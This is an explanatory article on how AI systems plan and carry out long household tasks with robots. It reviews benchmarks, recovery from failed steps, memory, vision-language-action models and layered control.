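The winning team, AxisTilted2, made training data by having a large model attempt practice tasks. The competition's own checker returned the model's errors, and the model tried again up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. The runners-up, SingaX, did no training. They had GPT-5 turn records of past errors into general rules, such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting", and added these rules to the prompt.

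AxisTilted2's model for action sequencing in BEHAVIOR had 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had probably learned exactly what this simulator requires, such as which steps a plan must spell out, and is unlikely to have learned more about kitchens than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 98% score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would plan in an unfamiliar house. This also suggests that Gemini lost some marks because it hadn't learned the simulator's conventions, not because it couldn't put household actions in order.

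VirtualHome was harder, even for a much larger model with 32 billion parameters. A follow-up competition, announced in Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, drops BEHAVIOR and keeps only VirtualHome.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also no longer represents current models well. It solved 161 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, so newer models would probably do better on the household tasks too.

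## Seeing the scene, tracking progress and recovering from failed steps

A program that checks a Blocksworld plan starts with a correct list of where every block is. A robot in a kitchen has to work out where objects are from camera images and keep that information up to date as things change. It does this in a loop, and every part can fail.

| Part of the loop | In the medicine errand | What can go wrong |
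|---|---|---|
| Look | Photograph the counter | A jug hides the carton |
| Locate | Mark the spoiled carton in the image | The robot marks the fresh one |
| Choose a step | Pick up the carton | It chooses "open drawer" with its hand full |
| Act | Close the fingers and lift | The carton slips |
| Check | See whether the carton is in the hand | A near miss looks like a grasp |
| Update memory | Record that the carton is in the bin | It records this before it has happened |
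| Revise | Skip "open drawer" if the drawer is open | It keeps to the old plan |

A system with a poor first plan can still finish the errand if it does the rest of the loop well.

### Finding the right object

Words are often too vague to tell a robot which object to pick up. Microsoft's article *GroundedPlanBench* describes a robot that has to put four napkins on a couch. One model wrote "napkin on the table" for all four. A second model, Embodied-R1, had to point to the object in each step and pointed to the same napkin every time. GPT-5.2 wrote more specific phrases, such as "top-left napkin", but Embodied-R1 still pointed to a single napkin for all of them.

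In *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether a model can plan the steps of a task and locate the objects at the same time. They wrote 1,009 tasks for 308 real scenes from a large collection of robot recordings. The model sees one image and writes a plan using only "grasp", "place", "open" and "close". It must draw a box around each object it grasps, opens or closes, and mark a point wherever it places something.

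A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by up to a third of its width. The model completes a task only if every action is right, though it can take the actions in any order when the order doesn't matter.

Each task comes with an explicit instruction, such as "put a spoon on the white plate", and an implicit one, such as "tidy up the table". Short tasks have one to four actions and long ones have nine to 26. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

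| System | Short, explicit | Long, explicit | Short, implicit | Long, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 42.7% | 57.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with Embodied-R1 | 41.8% | 8.4% | 31.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.9% | 14.0% | 23.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after extra training | 58.8% | 25.9% | 36.3% | 12.9% |

GPT-5.2 completed almost no tasks when it had to draw the boxes itself, but it completed 41.8% of the short explicit tasks when Embodied-R1 located the objects. It could work out many of the steps but couldn't give usable positions for them.

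The low scores for long implicit instructions are harder to interpret. People can tidy a table in many ways, and a sensible plan may not match the one the annotators wrote. The test also has no moving robot, so a plan can pass even if the arm couldn't reach the spoon.

For the extra training, Jung and colleagues automatically extracted about 43,000 plans from videos of robots. They also tested the trained model on ten tasks with a real robot arm, where success rose from 10% to 70%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the large improvement suggests that models can learn to locate objects much better from examples.

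### Planning from pictures without acting

*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from execution more completely, because the model only has to answer 699 questions about images. Of these, 259 test spatial cognition, such as telling real objects from reflections and combining several views of a room. Another 210 test temporal reasoning, such as putting photographs of a recipe in order and counting objects across a series of images without counting any twice. The other 230 test multistep planning, such as finding a route, packing containers of limited size and rearranging objects to match a target picture.

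Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched people's on all 200 answers they checked. The table shows the scores of the five commercial models among the 28 tested.

| Model | Spatial cognition | Temporal reasoning | Multistep planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
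| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Four of the five did better on planning than on spatial cognition, which counts against the view that AI sees well enough and only lacks the ability to plan. But the two categories contain different questions, and the spatial ones may just have been harder. The main results include no human scores that could settle this.

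The averages also hide large differences between types of question. Qwen3.8-Max correctly answered 92% of the questions about ordering actions under constraints, but only 38% of those about counting objects across images. In one case it mistook two different objects for the same one because their surroundings looked alike. Kimi-K3 correctly answered 80% of the questions about dependencies between actions, but only 10% of those about rearranging objects.

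Giving a model more images can make it less accurate. Feng and colleagues tested whether models could tell where objects were in relation to one another, first with one useful view and then with misleading views added. With four misleading views, the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B fell from 90.9% to 68.2%, and the small Qwen3.5-2B fell from 93.2% to 22.7%. A robot that walks around a kitchen collects many views that are irrelevant to the next step, so it needs a way to identify and ignore them.

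Letting a model reason at length before answering helped most with planning. Across ten models that could answer with or without extended reasoning, it raised scores by an average of 31 percentage points on the planning questions and 15 on the spatial ones. This fits the results from Blocksworld, where reasoning models did far better than earlier ones. Feng and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra.

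### Changing the plan after a look

Sometimes a robot can't work out the right plan until it has started the task. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 simulated household tasks in which the same instruction can need different actions depending on what the model sees. For example, the model may have to drink coffee from a mug, wash the mug and put it away. It plans to take the mug to the coffee machine, then sees that the mug is dirty and adds a step to wash it first. At the sink, it sees a wine bottle and a potato in the way, so it has to clear those before washing the mug.

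At each turn, the model writes all its remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the first. The model then receives images from before and after the action and a note on whether it succeeded. The simulator handles walking and gripping, and a "find" action brings any named object into view. A failed task therefore means the model misread the scene, lost track of something or planned badly.

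Tupini and colleagues also ran the tasks without images. The model still received the list of objects, the simulator's rules and the success or failure notes.

| Model | Tasks completed with images | Tasks completed without images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% |
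| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% |

This is useful evidence on LeCun's objection that language models repeat templates. Claude completed less than half as many tasks without images, so it must have been using what it saw to decide what to do. If it had followed a fixed template for each task, removing the images would have made little difference. The 36% it completed without images may be tasks where the usual plan happened to work, or where it could wash a dish in case it was dirty.

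Detailed error messages can partly make up for missing images. When the simulator explained each failure, for instance that a mug must be in the sink before the model can clean it, Qwen3-VL completed 38.3% of the tasks without images. It completed fewer with images and messages that reported only success or failure. Kimi-K2.5 completed only 41.4% with explanations but no images, compared with 68.8% with images. A robot in a real kitchen would not get these explanations, so tests that provide them can make a system look better at adapting than it is.

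Many failures began with small mistakes in reading the image. GPT-4o reported that a pan was on fire after mistaking reflections for flames. The simulator shows a held object floating at the bottom of the image, which looks much like an object resting on a table. A model that misjudges whether it is holding something will get the next step's precondition wrong, even if it plans well. Tupini and colleagues therefore drew a transparent hand over the held object. Without the hand, Kimi-K2.5 dropped to 61.4% and GLM-4.6V from 30.6% to 15.7%.

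Tupini and colleagues also tested models without the image from before the last action. Several did worse, but the two best did slightly better, with Claude rising to 77.8% and Gemini 3 Pro to 78.7%. The paper's conclusion that models do worse without the image therefore doesn't hold for all of them.

### Noticing a failed step

In AsgardBench, the simulator reports whether each action worked. A real robot usually has to determine this itself, often by using a vision-language model to check images of the result.

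*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could tell whether a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them with real robots. It scored the models on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. A model that always answered "success" would score 0.50.

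The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, getting roughly one judgment in four wrong. Models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general model. Performance depended mostly on what the model had to see. It was nearly perfect when an object had either visibly moved or not, but close to guessing when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. On assembly tasks of that kind, no model scored above 0.60.

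When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". A false success is worse for a robot than a false failure, because the robot leaves without the medicine bottle rather than just wasting time on another attempt. Asking the models to reason for longer did not remove the bias toward "success". Cropping the recording to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points.

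Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test any models from the GPT-6 generation, so current models may do better. A robot can also use other evidence, such as how far its fingers closed.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the robot never corrects a mistake. Its chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. Now suppose it notices every failure and can try each step a second time. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of finishing becomes

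(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ = 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. A robot that can retry once is therefore far more likely to finish, even though it is no better at any single attempt. A third attempt at each step would bring the chance to 99.8%.

The calculation assumes that the robot notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. To relax these assumptions, let *p* be the chance that a first attempt works, *d* the chance that the robot notices a failure, and *r* the chance that the retry works. Each step then succeeds with probability

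*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

The table gives the result for 20 steps when *p* is 95%.

| Failures noticed | Retries that work | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| 75% | 50% | 53% |
| All | 10% | 40% |
| All | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 95% | 75% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the scene as it was. If a robot drops an egg while making breakfast, it has to clean the floor and get another egg, and if that was the last egg, it can't finish the task. If one failure in five makes the task impossible to finish and retries after other failures work 95% of the time, the chance of finishing falls from 95% to 79%. False alarms can also undo steps that succeeded. A robot that wrongly believes it failed to switch on a lamp will press the switch again and turn the lamp off.

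Finally, the formula assumes that failures are independent. A gripper too wide for a drawer handle will probably fail on the second attempt for the same reason as on the first. Failures can also cluster by task, which makes long tasks more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. In GroundedPlanBench, about 75% of Gemini 3 Flash's individual actions on long explicit tasks were correct. Jung and colleagues count a grasp and the placement after it as one action, so a long plan has at least five actions. Five independent actions at 75% would all be correct 24% of the time, but Gemini completed 42.7% of these tasks. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

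### When the second attempt is harder

Recent tests suggest that retries are often much less likely to work than first attempts, at least for vision-language-action models. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 situations in which such models, or similar ones, had failed at simulated tabletop tasks. It then measured how often models started from the point of failure could still complete the task. The table shows the results for one model, OpenVLA-OFT, as a range across four sets of tasks.

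| Situation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal start | 95–98% |
| Missed a grasp, but nothing has changed | 39–57% |
| Object has moved but is still usable | 12–42% |
| Object needs putting right first, such as a displaced bowl | 9–25% |
| Something else now blocks the task | 0–9% |

Even when the failure had changed almost nothing, the model completed only about half the tasks, partly because situations where a model has already failed are harder than average. A robot that retries is in the same position, so the lower figure is the right one to use for *r*. The problem is most severe at the bottom of the table, where the robot has to add a step the original task didn't need.

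The same pattern appears on real hardware. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that, on a cheap robot arm, π0.5 recovered from about 31% of failures partway through a task, the best of the models tested, while SmolVLA recovered from about 3%.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, attribute much of this to training on demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong. A model that has never seen a dropped object has no example of what to do next. They add disturbances to the demonstrations so that the model learns to retry, and use a second model to watch the robot and call a "reset" skill when the scene needs restoring.

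Examples of recovery are only a partial solution, though. Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on recoveries that people had performed by remote control, and its recovery rate rose by only one to four percentage points. Models also recovered more often when they made fewer movements before checking the scene again, which is consistent with the case for closed-loop control.

Another approach is to have a planner handle recovery. In *Recova* (2026), an agent based on a language model watches the robot's progress and starts a recovery when something fails. It then checks that the scene is workable again before resuming the task. If the agent has no suitable recovery, a person demonstrates one, which the system can learn for next time.

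### Remembering what has been done

A robot can't always tell from one image how much of a task it has finished. A radio in its hand looks much the same before and after the robot presses the button, but the next step is different. To solve this, *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) gives the robot a short written record of its progress.

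A vision-language model reads the instruction, the current image and the previous diary entry. It then writes a new entry and the next subtask, which a vision-language-action model carries out. For the radio task, an entry might record that the robot has reached the radio and is about to lift it. The vision-language model keeps details such as the radio's colour while it needs them, then shortens the finished step to a few words, so the diary stays brief however long the task lasts.

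Xu and colleagues compared this system with π0.5 alone and measured the average share of stages completed.

| Task | Without diary | With diary |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio (simulated) | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Sort one package (simulated) | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Sort four packages (simulated) | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| Put a block on a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% |

Without the diary, the robot skipped steps. It picked up the radio, then moved on to putting it back on the table without pressing the button. It also tried to put packages in the final basket without scanning them. With the diary, it could record a missed grasp, open its gripper and try again, although nobody had programmed a separate recovery procedure.

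The diary doesn't help a robot that knows what to do but can't do it. Even with a diary, the robot pressed the radio's button in only 10% of attempts. The evidence is also limited, because the diary led to only one extra success in 20 trials on the real robot, and Xu and colleagues don't report how much the simulated scores vary between runs.

Written notes can also preserve mistakes. After each turn in AsgardBench, models wrote themselves a list of things to remember. Removing the list lowered Kimi-K2.5's score from 68.8% to 61.1% but raised GPT-4o's from 23.4% to 29.9%. Tupini and colleagues found that the list did not consistently help across models.

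#### Household jobs with thousands of steps

*When Robots Do the Chores* introduces LongAct Bench, a test of much longer tasks. It has 300 simulated household jobs, each with about nine goals spread over several rooms. One job is to set up a study by moving a laptop and a mug of pens to the desk, bringing coffee and turning on the lamp. By the paper's estimate, people typically need more than 500 steps and AI agents more than 2,000. Most of these are small movements, since moving a quarter of a metre or turning 30 degrees counts as one step. A 2,000-step episode is therefore much less demanding than a plan with 2,000 dependent actions.

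The same study introduces an agent called HoloMind, which uses a vision-language model in several roles:

- A high-level planner divides the request into goals and records which ones depend on others.
- A low-level planner looks up where the objects are and turns each goal into smaller ones.
- An executor chooses skills from a library.
- A critic reviews the results and decides whether to continue, make a small adjustment or plan again.

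HoloMind also keeps a map of the objects it has seen, with images from several angles, and a record of what it has done and learned. If it can't see an apple it is meant to pick up, the critic first has it turn to look, and triggers a new plan only if that fails.

| System | Goals met | Whole jobs completed | Movements | Object actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% | 376 | 57 |
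| HoloMind with GPT-5 | 59.0% | 16.0% | 1,982 | 25 |
| HoloMind with Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.2% | 15.0% | 1,692 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0.0% | 2,981 | 3 |

GPT-5 moved about five times as much as the person but handled objects less than half as often, so it seems to have spent much of its time looking for things. The person completed only 67% of the jobs, so GPT-5's 16% is better compared with that than with a perfect score. Failures clustered in certain jobs here too. If each of nine goals had an independent 59% chance of success, GPT-5 would have completed less than 1% of the jobs rather than 16%.

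The surrounding software mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen3-VL-32B met about eight times as many goals inside HoloMind as it did alone, and came close to GPT-5. The researchers then removed one part of HoloMind at a time. Without the critic, Qwen3-VL-32B met only 29.2% of the goals, and its object actions rose from 29 to 222 per job, which suggests it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Without the high-level planner, it met 32.6%.

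Removing the record of past actions and lessons left the share of goals met almost unchanged, at 51.3%, though the robot moved about 30% more. HoloMind still had its map of objects, so this result doesn't show that memory is unimportant. A language model classified the remaining errors, attributing 26% to memory and perception, 28% to planning and 46% to execution. Perception errors occurred even though the simulator had already outlined every object and measured its distance. The agent still had to decide which of several similar objects the instruction meant.

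#### Keeping the whole episode

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones can take in much more at once. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra its own earlier answers and regular camera images from the whole episode, with no summary. They used RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that depend on memory. Some require the robot to track a cube hidden under a container that swaps places with another, and others require it to repeat a motion a set number of times.

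Astra, which also set the positions of the robot's hand, succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes. People scored 90.5%, though they only chose skills and software handled the movement. The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard, a system trained on these tasks, had scored 60.8%. Astra's result is strong evidence that current language models can keep track of a physical task, at least over about a minute.

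Some of Astra's apparent memory failures came from problems with its input. When Jedlicki and colleagues had it choose skills, as the people had done, it first scored 77.8%. It received one image every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, so it could miss two containers changing places. More frequent images and a correction to one misleading prompt raised its score to 92.3%. The same changes barely helped GPT-4o, whose score rose from 30.8% to 31.9%.

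In an earlier run, Astra failed all 50 episodes of a task that depended on left and right. The camera faced the robot, so the robot's left appeared on the right of the image, and the instructions didn't specify whose left to use. After the researchers added a sentence to explain this, Astra succeeded in all 50.

Of Astra's 63 failures in the main test, 25 came from declaring the task finished too early. In 23 of these, the task was to push a cube to a target, and Astra stopped with its gripper closed when the benchmark required it to be open. These are mistakes under the benchmark's rules, but few people would say the robot had lost track of the task.

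Astra never needed more than 31 decisions in these episodes, whereas a household job could need hundreds. Keeping every image gets slower and more expensive as a task goes on, so longer tasks may still need a summary or map.

*EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model manage such a store itself. The model can mark places on an overhead map, save or delete images and update its list of what remains to be done. When a new task begins in the same building, the system clears its notes on the old task but keeps the map and its record of where things are. For instance, the model recorded the position of a piano while looking for a dresser, then went back to the piano when a later task was to find one. With a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, the system reached 66.5% of its targets on a test made up of a series of such searches, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system.

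### A humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

HomeBody (Huh et al., September 2026) runs the whole loop on a real robot. GPT-6 Astra directed a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before.

The robot started by exploring, following the instruction "You are a kitchen robot, please explore the space!" Astra chose where to go, and the robot collected video, laser distance measurements and a record of its own position. Astra then used this data to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator. The copy serves as a map, so Astra can send the robot to places that its camera can't currently see.

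The robot received a task only after that. Astra chose the steps and the objects, and called ready-made skills such as picking something up or opening a drawer. Each skill reported its result, so Astra could change its next decision if something had failed. The skills could also correct small errors themselves. For example, to open a drawer, the robot lined up its hand with the handle, hooked the handle and walked backwards. If it missed, it could try again.

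In one task, the robot had to gather the coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw away milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. It had to make several trips and keep track of which objects it had already dealt with. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out the bad carton "while you are at it". The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used images saved during exploration to work out which drawer to open. The robot handed over the medicine, then threw away the carton. Unlike the one-armed robot in the earlier example, it could use its right hand for the drawer and its left for the carton.

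This comes close to the behaviour that LeCun says AI lacks. The system turned a vague request into steps, found a hidden object and acted in a room that was new to it. But engineers had supplied the skills, so Astra didn't have to work out how to open a drawer. The robot had also explored and mapped the kitchen before it received its task, so the room was no longer unfamiliar. If someone had moved the medicine after that, the robot would have relied on its saved images and gone to the wrong drawer.

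HomeBody is a demonstration, and Huh and colleagues present videos of the two tasks without success rates, so readers can't tell how many attempts each one took. A robot that got each of nine actions right 80% of the time, with no retries, would complete the errand in about 13% of attempts, which is enough to get a good video. The robot was also slow, and the clip of it taking an object from a drawer plays at up to 14 times normal speed.

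## Turning steps into movement with models trained on robot data

HomeBody relied on ready-made skills, such as one for opening a drawer. Writing skills by hand is slow, and a skill that opens a drawer by hooking its handle won't work on one with a round knob. Lee says most companies in the current robotics boom instead use vision-language-action models, which learn movements from recordings of people operating robots. These models are good at short movements but much worse at keeping track of a long task, so engineers often pair them with a separate planner.

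### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model receives one or more camera images, an instruction such as "open the top drawer" and, in most designs, the robot's current joint positions. It outputs a short sequence of targets for the joints or the gripper. For a closed drawer, it might output ten hand positions, each a centimetre closer to the handle, with the fingers open. After the robot moves, the model receives new images and might then output targets that close the fingers.

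To train the model, people operate a robot by remote control while software records the images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Each recording is a *demonstration*. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the operators' commands as probable as possible. In a common version, this means minimising the sum

−Σ log P(operator's action at time *t* | images and joint positions at time *t*, instruction)

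A moment adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the operator's actual movement a probability of 50%, but only 0.11 if it gave that movement 90%. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. RT-2 output its movements as text, so Google could train it with much the same methods as a chatbot.

This sum doesn't depend on what happens to the drawer. The model learns what an operator would do in a similar scene, and it can do that without predicting the result. So by LeCun's definition, a model trained only in this way doesn't plan, even if it moves the robot smoothly.

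### RT-2 and π0.5

Before RT-2, Google had a vision-language model called PaLM-E that could write commands such as "move the blue block to the left". A smaller model on the robot turned those commands into movement. Lee describes how the RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the movements itself.

Collecting the demonstrations took far more work than collecting text does. Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and its staff recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Each robot averaged about 19 demonstrations per calendar day.

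RT-2 could combine its robot training with what it had learned from the internet. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she wasn't in the robot data. This is good evidence that the model could match familiar movements to new objects. It is little evidence of planning ability, because the task had only one step.

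Some of the RT-2 team left Google and co-founded Physical Intelligence, which released π0.5 in 2025. The company tested it on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which is harder than handling a new object on a familiar counter. π0.5 also does some planning itself, predicting the next subtask before it generates the movements. It became a standard baseline for other robot models. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked above it on one benchmark.

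### Why speed matters

The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. Williams notes that the model could issue only one to three commands a second. If a bottle is rolling along the counter at 10 centimetres a second, a robot that gets one command a second will reach for a spot up to 10 centimetres behind it.

A smaller model runs faster but usually has less general knowledge. Producing several movements at once also lets the robot receive targets more often. A model that runs twice a second and outputs ten targets each time gives the arm 20 targets a second. But the robot then works in open loop for half a second at a time, so it can't react to a slipping bottle until the next image.

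Sending images to a data centre adds a further delay, and the robot stops working if the connection drops. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a smaller Google DeepMind model that runs on the robot itself. Engineers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

Balance needs even faster reactions. Suppose a standing humanoid behaves like a pole that pivots at the ankles, with all its weight one metre up. If it starts at rest with a small lean and nothing corrects it, the lean after *t* seconds is roughly

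starting lean × cosh(*t* / 0.32)

where 0.32 seconds is the square root of the height divided by the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 1 degree grows to about 1.05 degrees after a tenth of a second, 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11 degrees after a full second. A robot that waited a second for each command might already be falling when the next one arrived.

### Three layers

A common solution is to divide the work among three programs that run at different speeds.

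| Layer | Its job when the robot opens the drawer | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, usually a vision-language model | Choose "open the drawer" and check that it is open | Up to a few decisions a second |
| Vision-language-action model | Move the hand to the handle, grip and pull | A few to tens of times a second |
| Controller | Adjust the legs and motors as the drawer gives way | Often hundreds of times a second |

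This arrangement lets the planner be large and slow, because the robot can stay upright and keep pulling while the planner works out the next step. An arm bolted to a table still needs a motor controller, but it doesn't have to balance. HomeBody uses ready-made skills instead of a middle layer.

By September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had a separate model for planning multistep tasks, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 monitors the room, chooses steps, passes them to a vision-language-action model and tracks progress. Parada says it can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

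The division of work between the lower layers can change. Earlier Gemini models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, while Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walked to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

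### Why one trained model loses its place

A model that works only from the current images and joint positions can't tell whether it has already pressed the radio's button. Suppose two moments in a task look identical, but the model should do X the first time and Y the second, and it chooses X with probability *q* and Y otherwise. Its chance of getting both right is

*q*(1 − *q*)

which is never more than 25%. Better hands or sharper cameras would not raise that limit, but a record of finished steps would.

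*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on a task of this kind with a real robot arm. After training on 30 demonstrations of the task, π0.5 succeeded in one of 20 attempts.

Models can also repeat a trained routine when the instruction calls for something else. Lei and colleagues put π0.5 in familiar simulated scenes but changed the instruction, for example by naming a different object or asking the robot to stop earlier. The model completed the new task 25% of the time and pursued the old one 60% of the time. This is a very literal example of LeCun's template objection, because the familiar scene often triggered the practised routine despite the new instruction.

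The same tendency makes recovery difficult. In one simulated task, a robot had to move two moka pots (small stovetop coffee makers). With a vision-language-action model alone controlling it, the robot dropped the left pot and then continued as if it had put the pot in place.

Training on longer demonstrations might help, but they take a lot of work to collect, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. A robot with ten skills has 100,000 possible five-step sequences, even if most are useless. A planner that can put familiar skills in a new order needs demonstrations of only the individual skills.

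### Calling a trained model as a tool

Lei and colleagues' own system, VLAs-as-Tools, joins a planner to π0.5 in this way. The planner, a vision-language model, sends π0.5 a type of movement, such as "reach", "grasp" or "pull", and a short instruction about the scene. Each type switches on its own small set of extra parameters in the vision-language-action model, because pulling a handle and pushing it need different movements even though the images look alike.

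As the robot moves, the model also estimates its progress on the current step from 0 to 1. To train this estimate, the researchers cut the demonstrations into single steps and labelled the images in each from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. When the estimate passes 0.9, the system starts the next step. If the fingers miss a bottle, the estimate should stop rising, and the planner then looks at the scene and revises its plan. The planner therefore doesn't have to inspect every movement.

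The table shows the share of tasks completed on five simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Standard π0.5 | VLAs-as-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| RoboTwin, eight one-armed tasks | 39.4% | 62.5% |
| CALVIN | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| RoboMemArena | 26.2% | 30.0% |
| RoboLab-120 | 28.5% | 34.8% |

The average gain is 8.9 percentage points, but RoboTwin accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the average would be 5.3 points. On RoboMemArena, which tests memory over several stages, the system completed only ten more episodes out of 260, a difference that could be due to chance.

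Adding a planner to standard π0.5 lowered its success rate from 92.4% to 80.4% on LIBERO-Long and from 39.4% to 30.0% on RoboTwin. The model had learned whole tasks, so it was bad at doing one requested piece and stopping. With the new training but no planner, it reached 96.0% on LIBERO-Long, and the planner added only another 1.2 points. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore came from the model following short instructions better.

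The planner seems to have mattered more on the real arm, where both versions trained on the same demonstrations. Success rose from 10 of 60 attempts to 35. In the task with the repeated scene, it rose from 1 of 20 attempts to 13, because the planner kept a record of the finished stages. Success rose less in the task with the most stages, from 5 of 20 attempts to 9.

These were three tabletop tasks with one robot and one camera. The system also needs new demonstrations for any type of movement missing from its training data, because the planner can only rearrange skills the robot already has.

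### Drawing the plan on the image

It is hard to tell a robot in words which of four napkins to pick up, so the planner in *LoHo-Manip* draws a line on the camera image to show where the hand should go. In *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to follow this line, which they call a visual trace.

For the medicine errand, the system would work roughly like this:

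1. The planner receives the current image, the request and its earlier list of finished steps.
2. It writes a new list, such as "done: open drawer; remaining: take medicine, go to armchair, hand it over".
3. It draws a line from the robot's hand to the medicine.
4. π0.5 follows the line for a short time, and the planner then looks again.

Because the planner rewrites the whole list each time, a failed step should stay on it. If the robot fails to grasp the medicine, the medicine is still visible in the drawer, so "take medicine" should remain on the list. This works less well when a failure leaves no visible trace, such as pressing a button too lightly, because the planner then has to rely on its own list, which may be wrong.

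The researchers also created artificial failures for training by editing the record of which object a robot had grasped. In one example, the robot has picked up sushi instead of corn. The planner changes the plan by adding a step that wasn't in the original task, "drop the sushi", and draws a path for trying again.

On a real arm, the planner ran about twice a second and π0.5 about ten times a second. The table shows scores out of 1 on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with five kinds of test.

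| Test | π0.5 alone | LoHo-Manip |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| New categories of object | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Common sense needed to identify the object | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Indirect instructions | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| New textures | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The biggest gain was on indirect instructions, where the robot has to infer what someone wants from a remark, such as one about preparing vegetable skewers. A language-based planner should be good at this. The score for new categories of object barely changed, which is more surprising, because the paper argues that a robot that can follow a line should be able to handle objects it has never encountered, as long as the planner can point to them. One possible reason is that a line across a flat image shows where an object is but not how to grip it. The researchers do report better results with new objects on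 a real arm.

Connecting the same planner to a different vision-language-action model, StarVLA, also raised that model's average score, from 0.18 to 0.24. The planner's knowledge of tasks can therefore be used with more than one robot model, though each model still has to learn to follow the lines.

### Difficult hand movements

A good plan doesn't help a robot that fails at the individual steps. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026.

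| Task | Robot's hand | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Use a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Pick up and place objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74% |
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 90% |

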